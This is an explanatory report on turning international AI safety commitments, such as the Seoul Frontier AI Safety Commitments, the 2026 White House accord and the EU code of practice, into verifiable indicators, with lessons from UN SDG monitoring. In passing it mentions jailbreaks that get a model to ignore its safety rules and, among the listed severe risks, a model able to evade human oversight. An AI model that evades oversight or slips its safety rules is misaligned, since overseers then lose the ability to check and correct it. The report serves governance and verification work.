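# Designing indicators to verify whether international AI safety commitments are being kept

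## What has been promised, and by whom?

Since 2023, governments and the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence have made public promises about its safety. Most of these promises concern general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) divide the dangers of such models into malicious use, such as cyberattacks or help with building chemical and biological weapons, and malfunction, which ranges from unreliable answers to people losing control of an AI system. They also note that many of the initiatives meant to limit these dangers rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. Courts do not enforce voluntary commitments, so the force of such a commitment depends largely on whether outsiders can tell if the party that made it is keeping it.

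Parties to older international agreements faced the same difficulty and dealt with it through measurement. Governments track the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals with an agreed list of statistics, countries in the Paris Agreement on climate change submit emissions figures that expert teams review, and inspectors under arms control treaties have counted missiles on site. Very few such systems exist for AI so far, partly because of how the promises are worded.

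### Some terms, and a refrigerator

A commitment is a public promise by a company or a state to do something or refrain from it, whether or not the law requires it. For example, a restaurant might promise its customers to keep its refrigerators at 5°C or colder. An indicator is a defined, repeatable measurement that serves as evidence of whether the party is keeping its commitment. For the restaurant, it might be the reading of a thermometer on the middle shelf at noon each day. The definition matters because a thermometer in the coldest corner before opening would give a lower reading for the same refrigerator. Monitoring is the collection of such readings over time.

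Compliance means doing what the commitment says, so the restaurant complies if its refrigerators stay at or below 5°C. Effectiveness is how much the commitment reduces risk, which here means how many fewer customers get food poisoning. A restaurant can comply fully and still make people ill because the cook never washes his hands, or it can break its promise by letting a refrigerator reach 6°C without anyone getting sick.

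Self-reporting means that the party that made the promise supplies the evidence about its own conduct, as when the cook writes the temperatures in a logbook. An inspector who only reads the logbook can confirm that the restaurant keeps one, but not that its entries are accurate. Independent verification means that someone else collects the evidence or tests it, as when the inspector brings her own thermometer.

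A thermometer can show whether a restaurant kept a promise to store food at a specific temperature, but not whether it kept a promise to store food "at appropriate temperatures". How well an AI commitment can be checked likewise depends on four features: whether it is legally binding, names a date, sets a quantity, and provides for a check.

| Commitment | Who made it | Binds in law? | Date | Quantity | Check |
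|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven developers, later sixteen companies | No | None | None | Some outside testing of models; none of compliance |
| G7 Hiroshima code, October 2023 | G7 governments, for companies to adopt | No | None | None | Voluntary self-reports to the OECD |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | No | None for any safety measure | None | None |
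| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | Sixteen companies, later twenty | No | Safety framework due by the French summit of February 2025 | None; each company sets its own thresholds | Publication, with exceptions |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | No | Shared risk thresholds, ahead of the French summit | None; the thresholds were still to come | None |
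| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Both governments | No treaty | Next round in November 2026 | No public threshold for an incident | None made public |
| US-China understanding on military AI, November 2026 | Both presidents | No treaty | None | None | None made public |

### The companies

The most detailed promises by companies are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024 at a summit in Seoul. They apply to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. The copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists sixteen signatories. Nine are American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI), two are South Korean (Samsung Electronics and Naver) and two are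 from the United Arab Emirates (the Technology Innovation Institute and G42). The other three are Canada's Cohere, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has an entry for further signatories on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as the chipmaker Nvidia, the start-up Magic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, which brings the total to twenty. Two of China's best-known developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, are on neither list, so the commitments do not cover them.

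One item in the document has a deadline. Each company undertook to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France, which opened on 10 February 2025. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anyone with a web browser can check whether a company has published one. (The four late signatories gave themselves three days.)

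The rest of the text consists of eight numbered commitments under three "outcomes". Commitments I to V fall under the first outcome, which is that companies identify, assess and manage risks. Companies will assess the risks of their models before releasing them and, "as appropriate", before and during training (I). They will set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how they chose them, and monitor how close a model comes to them (II). They will describe how they will keep risks within those thresholds, including how they will protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy (III). They will set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold (IV), and they will keep investing in their ability to do all this (V).

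Commitment IV is the strongest. In the extreme case, a company promises not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risks below the threshold.

Outcome 2 is accountability, and its one commitment (VI) is to keep the first five and assign people and resources to doing so. Outcome 3 is transparency. Under commitment VII, companies will publish how they are implementing the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They will also share more detail with trusted parties such as their home governments. Under commitment VIII, they will explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks of their models and their adherence to their own frameworks.

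The wording leaves companies a great deal of discretion. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the eight commitments, and the company alone decides what is appropriate. A company that involves no outsiders in its risk assessments still complies with commitment VIII if it says so. Each company also sets its own thresholds, and because the preamble allows its approach to "evolve", it may later raise them if it publishes the change and its reasons. A footnote adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, which rules out the vaguest thresholds. But such an assessment depends on tests of what a model can do, and Scholefield and colleagues described these tests in 2025 as an immature science, in which nobody yet knew how to make them valid, reliable and comprehensive.

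The Seoul text builds on two earlier documents. In July 2023 seven American developers made eight voluntary commitments at the White House, and nine more companies joined over the following year. They promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to share information about risks, to protect unreleased model weights, to reward outsiders who report flaws, to help users recognise AI-generated content, to publish what their models can and cannot do, to research risks to society, and to apply AI to major social problems. The Seoul preamble repeats this list almost item for item as "current best practices". The G7 countries' Hiroshima code of conduct, from October 2023, covers similar topics in eleven recommended actions. Since 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, has collected voluntary reports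 from companies on how they apply the code. None of the three documents sets a penalty for breaking it. Some legislatures have since made parts of them into legal reporting duties, and the White House concluded a further accord in September 2026.

An early pledge shows how loose wording makes a commitment hard to verify. At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to open their systems to government testing before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, the news site Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give the agreed access to the UK's AI Safety Institute, which was set up to do the testing. This account is second-hand, and a company might have had no new model to share in those months. The evidence came from journalists, and "yet to" could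 describe a breach or a delay. Determining which would require knowing which models the pledge covered, how long before release the testers should get them, and how deep their access should go.

### The governments

Governments have promised less, and in more general terms. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union recognised that frontier AI could cause serious harm and resolved to cooperate on understanding it. A smaller group of leaders made a similar declaration at Seoul. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists ten countries and the EU as parties, which affirm a "common dedication" to cooperation and dialogue. It is hard to imagine how a government could break such a promise, other than by withdrawing from the talks.

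The ministers who met in Seoul the next day went further. Twenty-seven countries and the EU, this time without China, aimed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI before the French summit, according to the law firm Freshfields' summary, *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Their examples of severe risk included a model that helps someone acquire chemical or biological weapons and a model that can evade human oversight. Unusually, the governments had named both a product and a date. But the statement issued in Paris in February 2025 contained no thresholds, and the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign it. The declaration of the New Delhi summit a year later was again voluntary.

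The ministers had only announced an aim, so "broken promise" may be too strong. The task was also hard. Researchers who have proposed international thresholds disagree widely, even when they use the simplest available measure, the computing power (compute) used to train a model. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, regulation would begin at between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range, and compute is only a rough proxy for danger. They propose a treaty with a compute threshold, compulsory audits above it, and an international network of AI safety institutes that could halt development. The treaty would include a number and a way to check compliance, which the summit declarations lack, but no government has agreed to it.

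One treaty on AI exists, the Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention, which binds states that ratify it once it enters into force. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no limits on frontier models.

The newest promises come from the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for frontier AI. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), at a summit otherwise without major breakthroughs. A first dialogue had already taken place that month within the two countries' trade talks, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).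 The two governments described the agreement differently. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state agency Xinhua, calls it a dialogue on artificial intelligence, with the next round "in November". The White House called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred term for the technology, and expected the next meeting "by November", according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

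On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had announced a date for the November round. A week later, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described it as set for that month in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the two sides should discuss next. Neither article settles whether the delegations met in the six days that remained. The promise to meet is still the easiest of all these commitments to check, because it only requires confirming that a meeting took place. But a meeting does not by itself make anyone safer, and the agenda is uncertain. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke beforehand of sharing testing methods and checking advanced systems before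 release. EconoTimes noted that China's public summary listed no such items.

The incident channel is a more substantial promise but a much harder one to judge. Neither government has said publicly which incidents call for a message, how quickly it must be sent, or who would staff the line. If the channel stayed silent for a year, an outsider could not tell whether nothing serious had happened or one side had kept quiet, and without a definition of a reportable incident, could not say whether keeping quiet was a violation. Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the mechanism must not remain a verbal agreement. It said the two sides would have to settle what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report and how fast, what information to share, and what follows if one of them fails to report. Abiri objects that a notification comes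 after something has gone wrong, and argues that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

In November the two presidents met again, in Shenzhen, and reached an understanding on military AI. The American account comes from a television interview that Bessent gave on 20 November, which Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent said both that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first wording would cover a drone choosing its route, while the second might cover only the launch of an offensive. A Caixin headline from the day of the meeting gives the Chinese side's emphasis as keeping AI under human control and does not mention the military. It is also unclear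 what "involved" requires of the human, who might weigh each target or approve a list in seconds. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, as of 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work in practice. The presidents' next chance to put it in writing is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

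## How is a promise turned into an indicator?

To check whether a company or government is keeping a promise, someone first has to rewrite it as something measurable. One example is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts wrote in several drafts and companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) proposed that companies keep reassessing the risks of their most capable models after release. One of its indicators for this was the percentage of tests for the highest level of risk that a company re-runs every six months, with a target of 100%. Turning a promise into such a number takes five steps.

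1. Isolate one duty. The proposal covered reassessing risks, reducing them where needed, and acting sooner after a serious incident. This indicator follows only the re-running of tests.
2. Name the duty-holder. Here it is the company that supplies the model, and not a firm that builds a product on top of it.
3. State what would count as a breach. In this case, it is a relevant test that the company has not repeated within six months.
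4. Choose something observable. Nobody can see diligence directly, but test runs leave dated records.
5. Fix the unit (a percentage of tests), the threshold (100%), the source (whose records count), the frequency (how often someone takes the reading) and the baseline (the starting point for comparison).

The drafters' one-line indicator left out the data source and the baseline. If the company supplies the records, the indicator relies on self-reporting. Without a baseline, a company could drop half its tests, re-run the other half and still score 100%. Fixing the list of tests on the day of release would prevent this.

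It also matters to define a breach before looking for data, because anyone who starts with the data will be tempted to measure whatever is easy to find.

### Choosing a good measure

An indicator is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, and reliable if repeated measurements of the same thing give the same result. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too low is reliable but not valid.

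The EU code distinguishes two kinds of validity in tests of AI models. A test has internal validity if its result is true in the test setting and isn't caused by a flaw such as a small sample or a model that saw the answers in training. It has external validity if the result also shows how the model behaves elsewhere. The EU code calls a test reproducible if other researchers get consistent results with the same data, computer code and conditions. A reproducible test can still lack external validity. For example, if testers give a model little time and no tools, every laboratory may get the same low score, even though a determined criminal could get the model to do far more.

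The indicators that observers agree on most easily often have weak validity. Any two observers will agree on whether a company has published a safety framework, but publication is poor evidence that the company's staff follow it.

A yes/no measure suits an act that a party either performs by a certain date or does not, while the quality of that act needs to be graded. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers' frameworks in per cent and gave one developer 25% for matching its security measures to levels of danger. The developer had promised "rigorous security protocols" for one situation without defining "rigorous", and had no such rule for other situations. A yes/no measure would have hidden that partial effort. However, grades are less reliable because two reviewers may read the same document differently, so each grade needs a written description.

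Continuous measures, such as the percentage of tests re-run, also show trends and near misses. But once someone sets a threshold, the result is again yes or no, and a small error can change it when the measure is close to the threshold.

### Rules, actions and results

Human rights treaties contain promises at least as broad as those about AI, and United Nations officials have worked for years on measuring them. The standard scheme comes from *Human Rights Indicators* (2012), a guide by the UN's human rights office (OHCHR). The method first identifies the "attributes" of a right, or its main parts, and then develops a cluster of indicators for each one (*UN Publishes Guide for Measuring Human Rights*, 2013).

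The indicators are of three types. Structural indicators cover rules and bodies, such as ratified treaties, laws and institutions. Process indicators cover what a government does, and outcome indicators cover the results for people. Indicators for maternal health might include a law that guarantees free maternity care (structural), the share of births that a trained midwife attends (process) and the number of women who die in childbirth (outcome). A country may have the law but no midwives. It may also train thousands of midwives, yet deaths may still rise because of an epidemic. Using all three types makes it easier to distinguish a government that is not trying from one that is trying and failing.

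A United Nations report (2011) defines an indicator as "specific information on the state of an object, event, activity or an outcome" that relates to human rights norms, so an indicator need not be a number. In an earlier UN paper (2006), officials described the assessment of human rights as "essentially a qualitative and quasi-judicial exercise" that numbers could streamline. On that view, an indicator provides evidence for a judgement but does not replace it.

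The scheme carries over to AI fairly well for rules and actions. Whether a company has a safety framework is a structural indicator, and the share of its models that it tests before release is a process indicator. Outcomes are harder to use as indicators because the worst ones are rare or have never happened. Suppose a company's models carried a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, which almost anyone would consider far too high. The company would still have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of getting through five years without one, so a clean record would be little evidence that its models are safe.

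Aviation regulators have the same problem. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. Regulators can't observe a new design for that long before approving it, so engineers estimate the risk by tracing the chains of failures that could lead to a crash.

### Pairing dangers with safeguards

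*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach to AI. It was written mostly by people at SaferAI, which also rates AI companies' risk management. The framework starts with a risk tolerance, a level of risk that a developer must not exceed, ideally expressed as a probability and a severity per year. It then translates that tolerance into two kinds of indicator. Key risk indicators measure danger, usually by a model's score on a test of some dangerous ability, and key control indicators measure how well the safeguards work.

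Each risk threshold is paired with a control threshold. If a model reaches the first, its safeguards must reach the second, and if they cannot, the developer must pause development until they do. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of tasks from hacking competitions. The developer must then protect the model's weights at "security level 3", on a scale of how hard they are to steal, to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year.

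Setting any two of the three quantities (tolerance, danger and safeguards) determines the third. Suppose experts estimate that a model without safeguards would have a 5% chance per year of causing that damage. To bring this down to 1%, the safeguards must remove at least 80% of the risk. If the next model's unprotected risk is 10%, they must remove at least 90%. In general, with a tolerance T and an unprotected risk U, the safeguards must remove at least a share 1 − T/U. Conversely, if a developer's safeguards can remove only 80% of the risk, it has to stop at models with an unprotected risk of 5%. Campos and colleagues consider this the more realistic case, since few safeguards exist for the gravest risks and developers mostly have to treat the existing ones as fixed.

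Control indicators can cover protection against theft, protection against misuse, and evidence that a dangerous model will behave safely. For misuse, a developer could count the monthly conversations that involve a "jailbreak", a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. For evidence of safe behavior, Campos and colleagues suggest measuring the share of a model's internal components that researchers can reverse-engineer, but as of early 2025 they knew of no method that gave strong guarantees.

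Estimating U is the hard part. Campos and colleagues propose surveys in which experts judge, for instance, which hacking task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of infecting a large company by ten percentage points. They concede that linking test scores to real harm remains difficult. The threshold may also separate models that are equally dangerous. Cybench has 40 tasks, so a model that solves 23 of them stays below 60%, while one that solves 24 triggers the stricter security. Still, the method has an advantage over a promise of "appropriate" safeguards, because critics can see the estimates and dispute them.

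Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process, as they do in aviation. Until that happens, they want each developer to publish its own. A developer that doesn't publish a tolerance still sets one through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders cannot tell what it is.

### Example 1: the Seoul promise

Commitment IV of the Seoul text contains two versions of the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose severe risks exceed the company's own threshold. In the first, companies undertake to have processes for going ahead only if "they assess" that the remaining risks would stay below the threshold. In the second, they commit not to go ahead at all if safeguards cannot keep the risks below it. A company breaks the first version by releasing a model without a favourable assessment, which an outsider with access to the company's documents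 can check. Under the second version, the company also breaks its promise if the assessment was favourable but wrong, and checking for that requires testing the model itself.

Developing and deploying are also separate duties. The table covers deployment, which is easier to observe.

| Step | Possible choice |
|---|---|
| Duty | Not to release a model whose severe risks exceed the company's own threshold |
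| Duty-holder | Each signatory, for each of its frontier models |
| Breach | Releasing a model without a prior assessment that puts every severe risk below its threshold, or with one that outside tests contradict |
| Observable | Dates of the release and the assessment; results of outside tests |
| Unit and threshold | Number of releases in breach; none allowed |
| Source | The company's reports, then outside testers |
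| Frequency | At each release, and every six months afterwards |
| Baseline | The safety framework in force when training began |

The baseline matters because the Seoul text lets companies revise their frameworks. Suppose a company begins training a model under one threshold and openly raises it a week before release. An observer who had kept the old version could report that the model stayed within the new threshold but exceeded the old one.

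The indicator also needs a clear threshold for what counts as a breach. The developer that promised "rigorous" security, for example, scored the risk remaining after safeguards on a scale up to 64 but set no maximum acceptable score, so no score would count as a breach. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that the developer could easily add a maximum for each type of risk.

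To verify the duty not to develop, the observer would need to know about the company's internal training runs. A single check at the end of training would come too late, because a developer learns what a model can do only as training proceeds. The EU drafters suggested assessing risks at set points during training, for example after every two- to fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for more efficient methods).

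Even a well-built version of this indicator measures compliance and gives little information about effectiveness. A cautious company might set a strict threshold, exceed it and cancel a release, while a rival with a lax threshold releases an equally dangerous model and records no breach. The public could not tell which company is safer by comparing their number of breaches. The EU drafters tried to reduce this problem by asking for risk levels on a scale comparable across companies, "where possible".

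### Example 2: the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump published "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. The accord is a national pledge by American companies, but they would matter to almost any international agreement. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes its four points as mainly concerning independent audits and "robust internal controls". *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) notes that the document is one page long and names no consequences for a company that ignores it.

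It also had no dates, so no company could be late. On 3 December, the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on deadlines. The news site Semafor, which first reported them, called the accord "nonbinding" (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The White House then published five deliverables, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The last two columns below apply the UN scheme and show what the wording leaves open.

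| Deadline | Deliverable | Type | What a company could lack and still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Structural | A team with enough staff or authority |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Structural | A finished audit |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Structural | Any working control |
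| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Structural | Strict standards |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene independent board members, who would check whether the company is complying | Process | The meeting |

Four of the five items concern bodies and documents, one concerns a process, and none concerns results. The process item begins with "aim to", so a company whose committee never met could still claim to have complied.

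The promise to "hire an external auditor by 31 December" is easy to turn into an indicator. Each of the six companies is a duty-holder, and a company is in breach if it has no signed contract by the end of that day. The unit is a yes or no for each company, and the threshold is six out of six. The source could be the company's announcement, confirmed by the auditor, and one check in early January is enough. The baseline would record which companies already had an outside auditor when they signed the accord in September, since those companies could pass without doing anything new.

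This indicator is reliable, and it is valid for the narrow question of whether each company has hired an auditor, but it does not show whether any auditing has taken place. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The deliverable also does not specify which models the auditor examines, what access they get, or what standard they apply. A company could keep its promise in full by signing a contract on 30 December for a review of its written policies that finishes in 2029. The promise also leaves open who receives the results. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wants auditors to report to a federal agency rather than to the company's leaders, according to The News International.

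A completed audit would be a stronger deliverable. Each company could promise that by 30 June 2027 an outside auditor will have used a named standard to test every frontier model the company has released since the accord, and will have published a summary. Completion of the audit would be a process indicator. Another could count how many of the auditor's serious findings the company fixes within 90 days.

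### The indicators that the EU dropped

The drafters of the EU code tried to write indicators of this more demanding kind. Under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, officials should aim for codes that include "key performance indicators as appropriate". The second draft, from December 2024, accordingly attached potential indicators to many of its measures, and the drafters called them preliminary. Some had numerical targets:

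- Companies would define an unacceptable level for 100% of the risks they had identified.
- For the highest level of risk, 80% of the tests in a model report would be "state-of-the-art", and other researchers would have reproduced 50% of them.
- Larger companies would devote 10% of their research hours to exploratory safety work.
- Companies would spend 75% as many engineering hours on drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities in tests as on their largest project unrelated to safety.

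Three months later, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the indicators. The experts who chaired the drafting wrote that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead, and that readers should not expect indicators in the final version. The drafters did move some of the copyright indicators into the text of the measures, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*.

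The chairs did not explain the decision in that passage, but other documents suggest a reason. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objected that the quotas of engineering hours would lock in current methods and discourage companies from developing better techniques and automated tools. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) reports that the chairs stressed balancing clear commitments with the flexibility to adapt as technology evolves. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025), a legal news summary, also presents the third draft as giving companies more room in how they meet the code's aims. Together, these documents make flexibility the most likely reason, but they do not prove that industry pressure caused the decision.

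The argument continued after the change. Another industry paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, still found parts of the text "overly complex" and "inflexible". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, complained that the safeguards were considerably weaker than in the first draft.

The objection to the hours quota is a good one, because a company that automated its testing would spend fewer hours and score worse, even if its tests improved. A company could also comply by assigning engineers to work that finds nothing, which is the box-ticking that critics of precise targets fear. Other targets were less precise than they looked. Calculating the share of tests that are "state-of-the-art" requires deciding which tests qualify. The draft defined them as methods that most AI safety researchers would accept as among the best, so the 80% figure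 depended on a survey that nobody had conducted.

Flexible duties have the opposite weakness. The final code, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), relies on duties such as keeping to at least the state of the art. Such a duty becomes stricter as methods improve, without anyone rewriting it. But to show a breach, a regulator must first establish what the state of the art was on the day in question, and the company's experts will probably disagree. Campos and colleagues warn that if no risk tolerance is defined, risk can rise gradually as models become more capable, and no one ever has to admit that it has become too high.

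The industry paper on the second draft proposed "outcome-oriented" indicators as a solution. These could work well for everyday failures. For example, a developer could promise that outside testers will jailbreak its model in fewer than 1% of attempts, and choose its own methods for meeting that target. But catastrophes happen too rarely to be counted, so any usable indicator for them has to track a test score, a safeguard or an action.

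Giving each indicator an expiry date would address much of the concern about fast change. The drafters already wanted companies to review their tests every six months and retire those that no longer worked, and officials could review thresholds on the same schedule. The thresholds would stay fixed between reviews, so a company could not change them when they became inconvenient. Some promises do not involve the trade-off. For example, a completion date for the White House accord's audits would not tie anyone to a particular testing method.

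## What did the Sustainable Development Goals show about indicators?

The drafters of the EU code dropped their indicators after three months, but the United Nations has used a much larger set for about ten years to track the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs). All 193 member states adopted the goals in 2015 and hope to reach them by 2030. The goals cover poverty, health, education, climate, peace and much else.

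The fullest account of this experience is *Lessons from a Decade of Sustainable Development Goal Monitoring* (2026), a review by IAEG-SDGs, the expert group that chose the indicators. The group wrote it for the UN Statistical Commission, where countries' chief statisticians agree on common methods. Many of the 26 people on the review team had helped build the system they were reviewing, so the problems they admit are more convincing than their praise. Koerber, a political scientist, is more critical in *Eyes on the data* (2024), and argues that flaws in the indicators help explain why the world will probably miss the goals.

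### How the system works

The 17 goals divide into 169 targets, and each target has at least one indicator. For example, Goal 3 is good health, target 3.1 is to bring maternal deaths below 70 per 100,000 live births, and indicator 3.1.1 is that rate. The UN Statistics Division's *Global indicator framework for the Sustainable Development Goals* has 251 entries, but thirteen indicators appear under two or three targets each, so 234 are unique.

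National statistical offices supply most of the data. Each indicator also has a custodian agency, an international body responsible for its method. The custodian writes the definition, collects the national figures, checks its estimates with the countries concerned and calculates regional and global totals. The World Health Organization is the custodian for the indicator on maternal deaths.

Statisticians from 28 countries make up the expert group that selects the indicators, and the international agencies attend as observers. UN agencies had led this work under the Millennium Development Goals, which the SDGs replaced. The Statistical Commission put countries in charge of the SDG indicators so that they would accept the results as their own. The Commission agreed on the list in March 2017, and the General Assembly adopted it that July. The group refines the list slightly every year and carried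 out larger reviews in 2020 and 2025.

The UN's published figure for a country may differ from the one the country reported. The UN Statistics Division's *Note to the reader* (2026) explains that custodian agencies often adjust national data to make countries comparable, and that they estimate missing data. They are supposed to consult the national offices fully when they do this. According to the IAEG-SDGs review, however, many offices still know little about how agencies alter their figures, and disagreements sometimes delayed publication in the early years. Koerber describes a written complaint from China that one indicator relied on ratings by experts at the UN's food agency instead of data from countries.

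### Targets first, measurement later

Governments negotiated the targets between 2012 and 2015. Statisticians sent the negotiators 29 briefing notes, matched possible indicators to the draft targets, and advised that targets should have numbers and dates wherever possible. But the statisticians had no formal part in the decisions, and the negotiators settled the wording without establishing that the targets could be measured. The expert group then had to find indicators for the targets without being able to change them.

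Only about 30% of the targets state a level to be reached. Target 3.1 does, but target 17.17 is to "encourage and promote" effective partnerships, without saying how much is enough. As a result, there is no common method for judging overall progress. In its *Key Messages The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (2026), the UN Statistics Division found 36% of the targets with trend data on track or making moderate progress. Weeks earlier, a UN-sponsored research network had projected that the world would achieve only 16% of targets by the deadline, according to WAME's *Publication of the Sustainable Development Report 2026* (2026). The two figures measure different things, since a target can make moderate progress and still be missed, but a government could quote whichever suits it.

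The timetable added to these problems, because the Commission wanted a complete list by March 2016, which gave the expert group nine months. In that time the group held three public consultations and received more than 12,000 comments. It soon gave up on finding one indicator per target because many targets combined several aims. Koerber cites earlier research that estimated influential indicators take five to ten years to develop, with the people who will use them taking part.

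The work was officially technical, but governments tried to influence it. The IAEG-SDGs review acknowledges that some members of the group had instructions from their governments to oppose politically sensitive indicators. Some custodian agencies also lobbied national ministries for indicators whose methods the group doubted. The review doesn't name the governments or the indicators, and it adds that the pressure eased as people got used to working together. Koerber quotes a description of the first meeting, which diplomats also attended, as a "shouting match", and reports that the group has stayed away from New York ever since to avoid the diplomats.

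Such pressure may have affected how the goals measure inequality. A draft list from March 2015 included the Palma ratio, which compares the income of the richest 10% of a population with that of the poorest 40%, but it disappeared during the final negotiations. The Gini coefficient was later added, but it is less sensitive to changes at the very top and bottom of the income distribution. Koerber attributes the omission of the Palma ratio to national elites who wanted to keep extreme wealth off the agenda. That is plausible, though the evidence for the motive is circumstantial.

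Politics also helped measurement. According to the review, the SDGs made it politically easier for statisticians to measure bribery, corruption and illicit financial flows, which many governments had not measured. An official who could not otherwise have justified a survey on bribery could point out that the government had signed up to the SDGs.

A 2015 estimate put the cost of monitoring the goals at $1 billion a year, and a 2016 estimate put it at roughly $3 billion a year for low- and middle-income countries alone. The expert group did not necessarily consider such estimates when it chose the indicators. Countries and agencies expected new funding, but most of it never came. Many statistical offices now have more to measure with flat or shrinking budgets. Total development aid fell by a record 23% in 2025.

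### The three tiers

By 2016 the expert group had a list of indicators, but nobody yet knew how to measure all of them. The group therefore graded each indicator by whether it had an agreed method and regular data.

| Tier | Method | Data | At adoption | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Clear concept, with an internationally established method and standards | Countries produce data regularly, for at least 50% of countries and of the population in every region where the indicator is relevant | 83 | 165 |
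| II | Same as Tier I | Countries do not produce data regularly | 59 | 61 |
| III | No internationally established method or standards yet, but work on them is under way or planned | No requirement | 83 | 0 |
| Mixed | Components of the indicator fall into different tiers | Varies by component | 5 | 8 |

The totals are 230 and 234, and the numbers had not changed by 30 March 2026, according to IAEG-SDGs' *Tier Classification for Global SDG Indicators* (2026). A tier describes how ready an indicator is for use, not whether countries are doing well or whether the indicator validly measures its target. Even a Tier I indicator may lack data for almost half the countries in a region. At a meeting in October 2019, IAEG-SDGs promoted fifteen indicators from Tier II to Tier I and demoted three for lack of data, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations.

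By March 2020, Tier III was empty. The review describes this as a success, and much of it was, because agencies and countries wrote dozens of new methods in a few years. But the empty tier somewhat overstates the progress. In a 2019 conference paper, Gennari et al. point out that the group issued written criteria for leaving Tier III only in March 2017. The new rules required pilot tests in a regionally balanced sample of countries, and many of the indicators that had moved up earlier might have failed them. Deleting unready indicators also shrinks the tier, and the 2020 review made 36 major changes, including deletions and replacements. The 2025 review did not accept Tier III proposals, which kept the indicator list usable but excluded any subject that nobody had yet learned to measure.

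### Counting the dead

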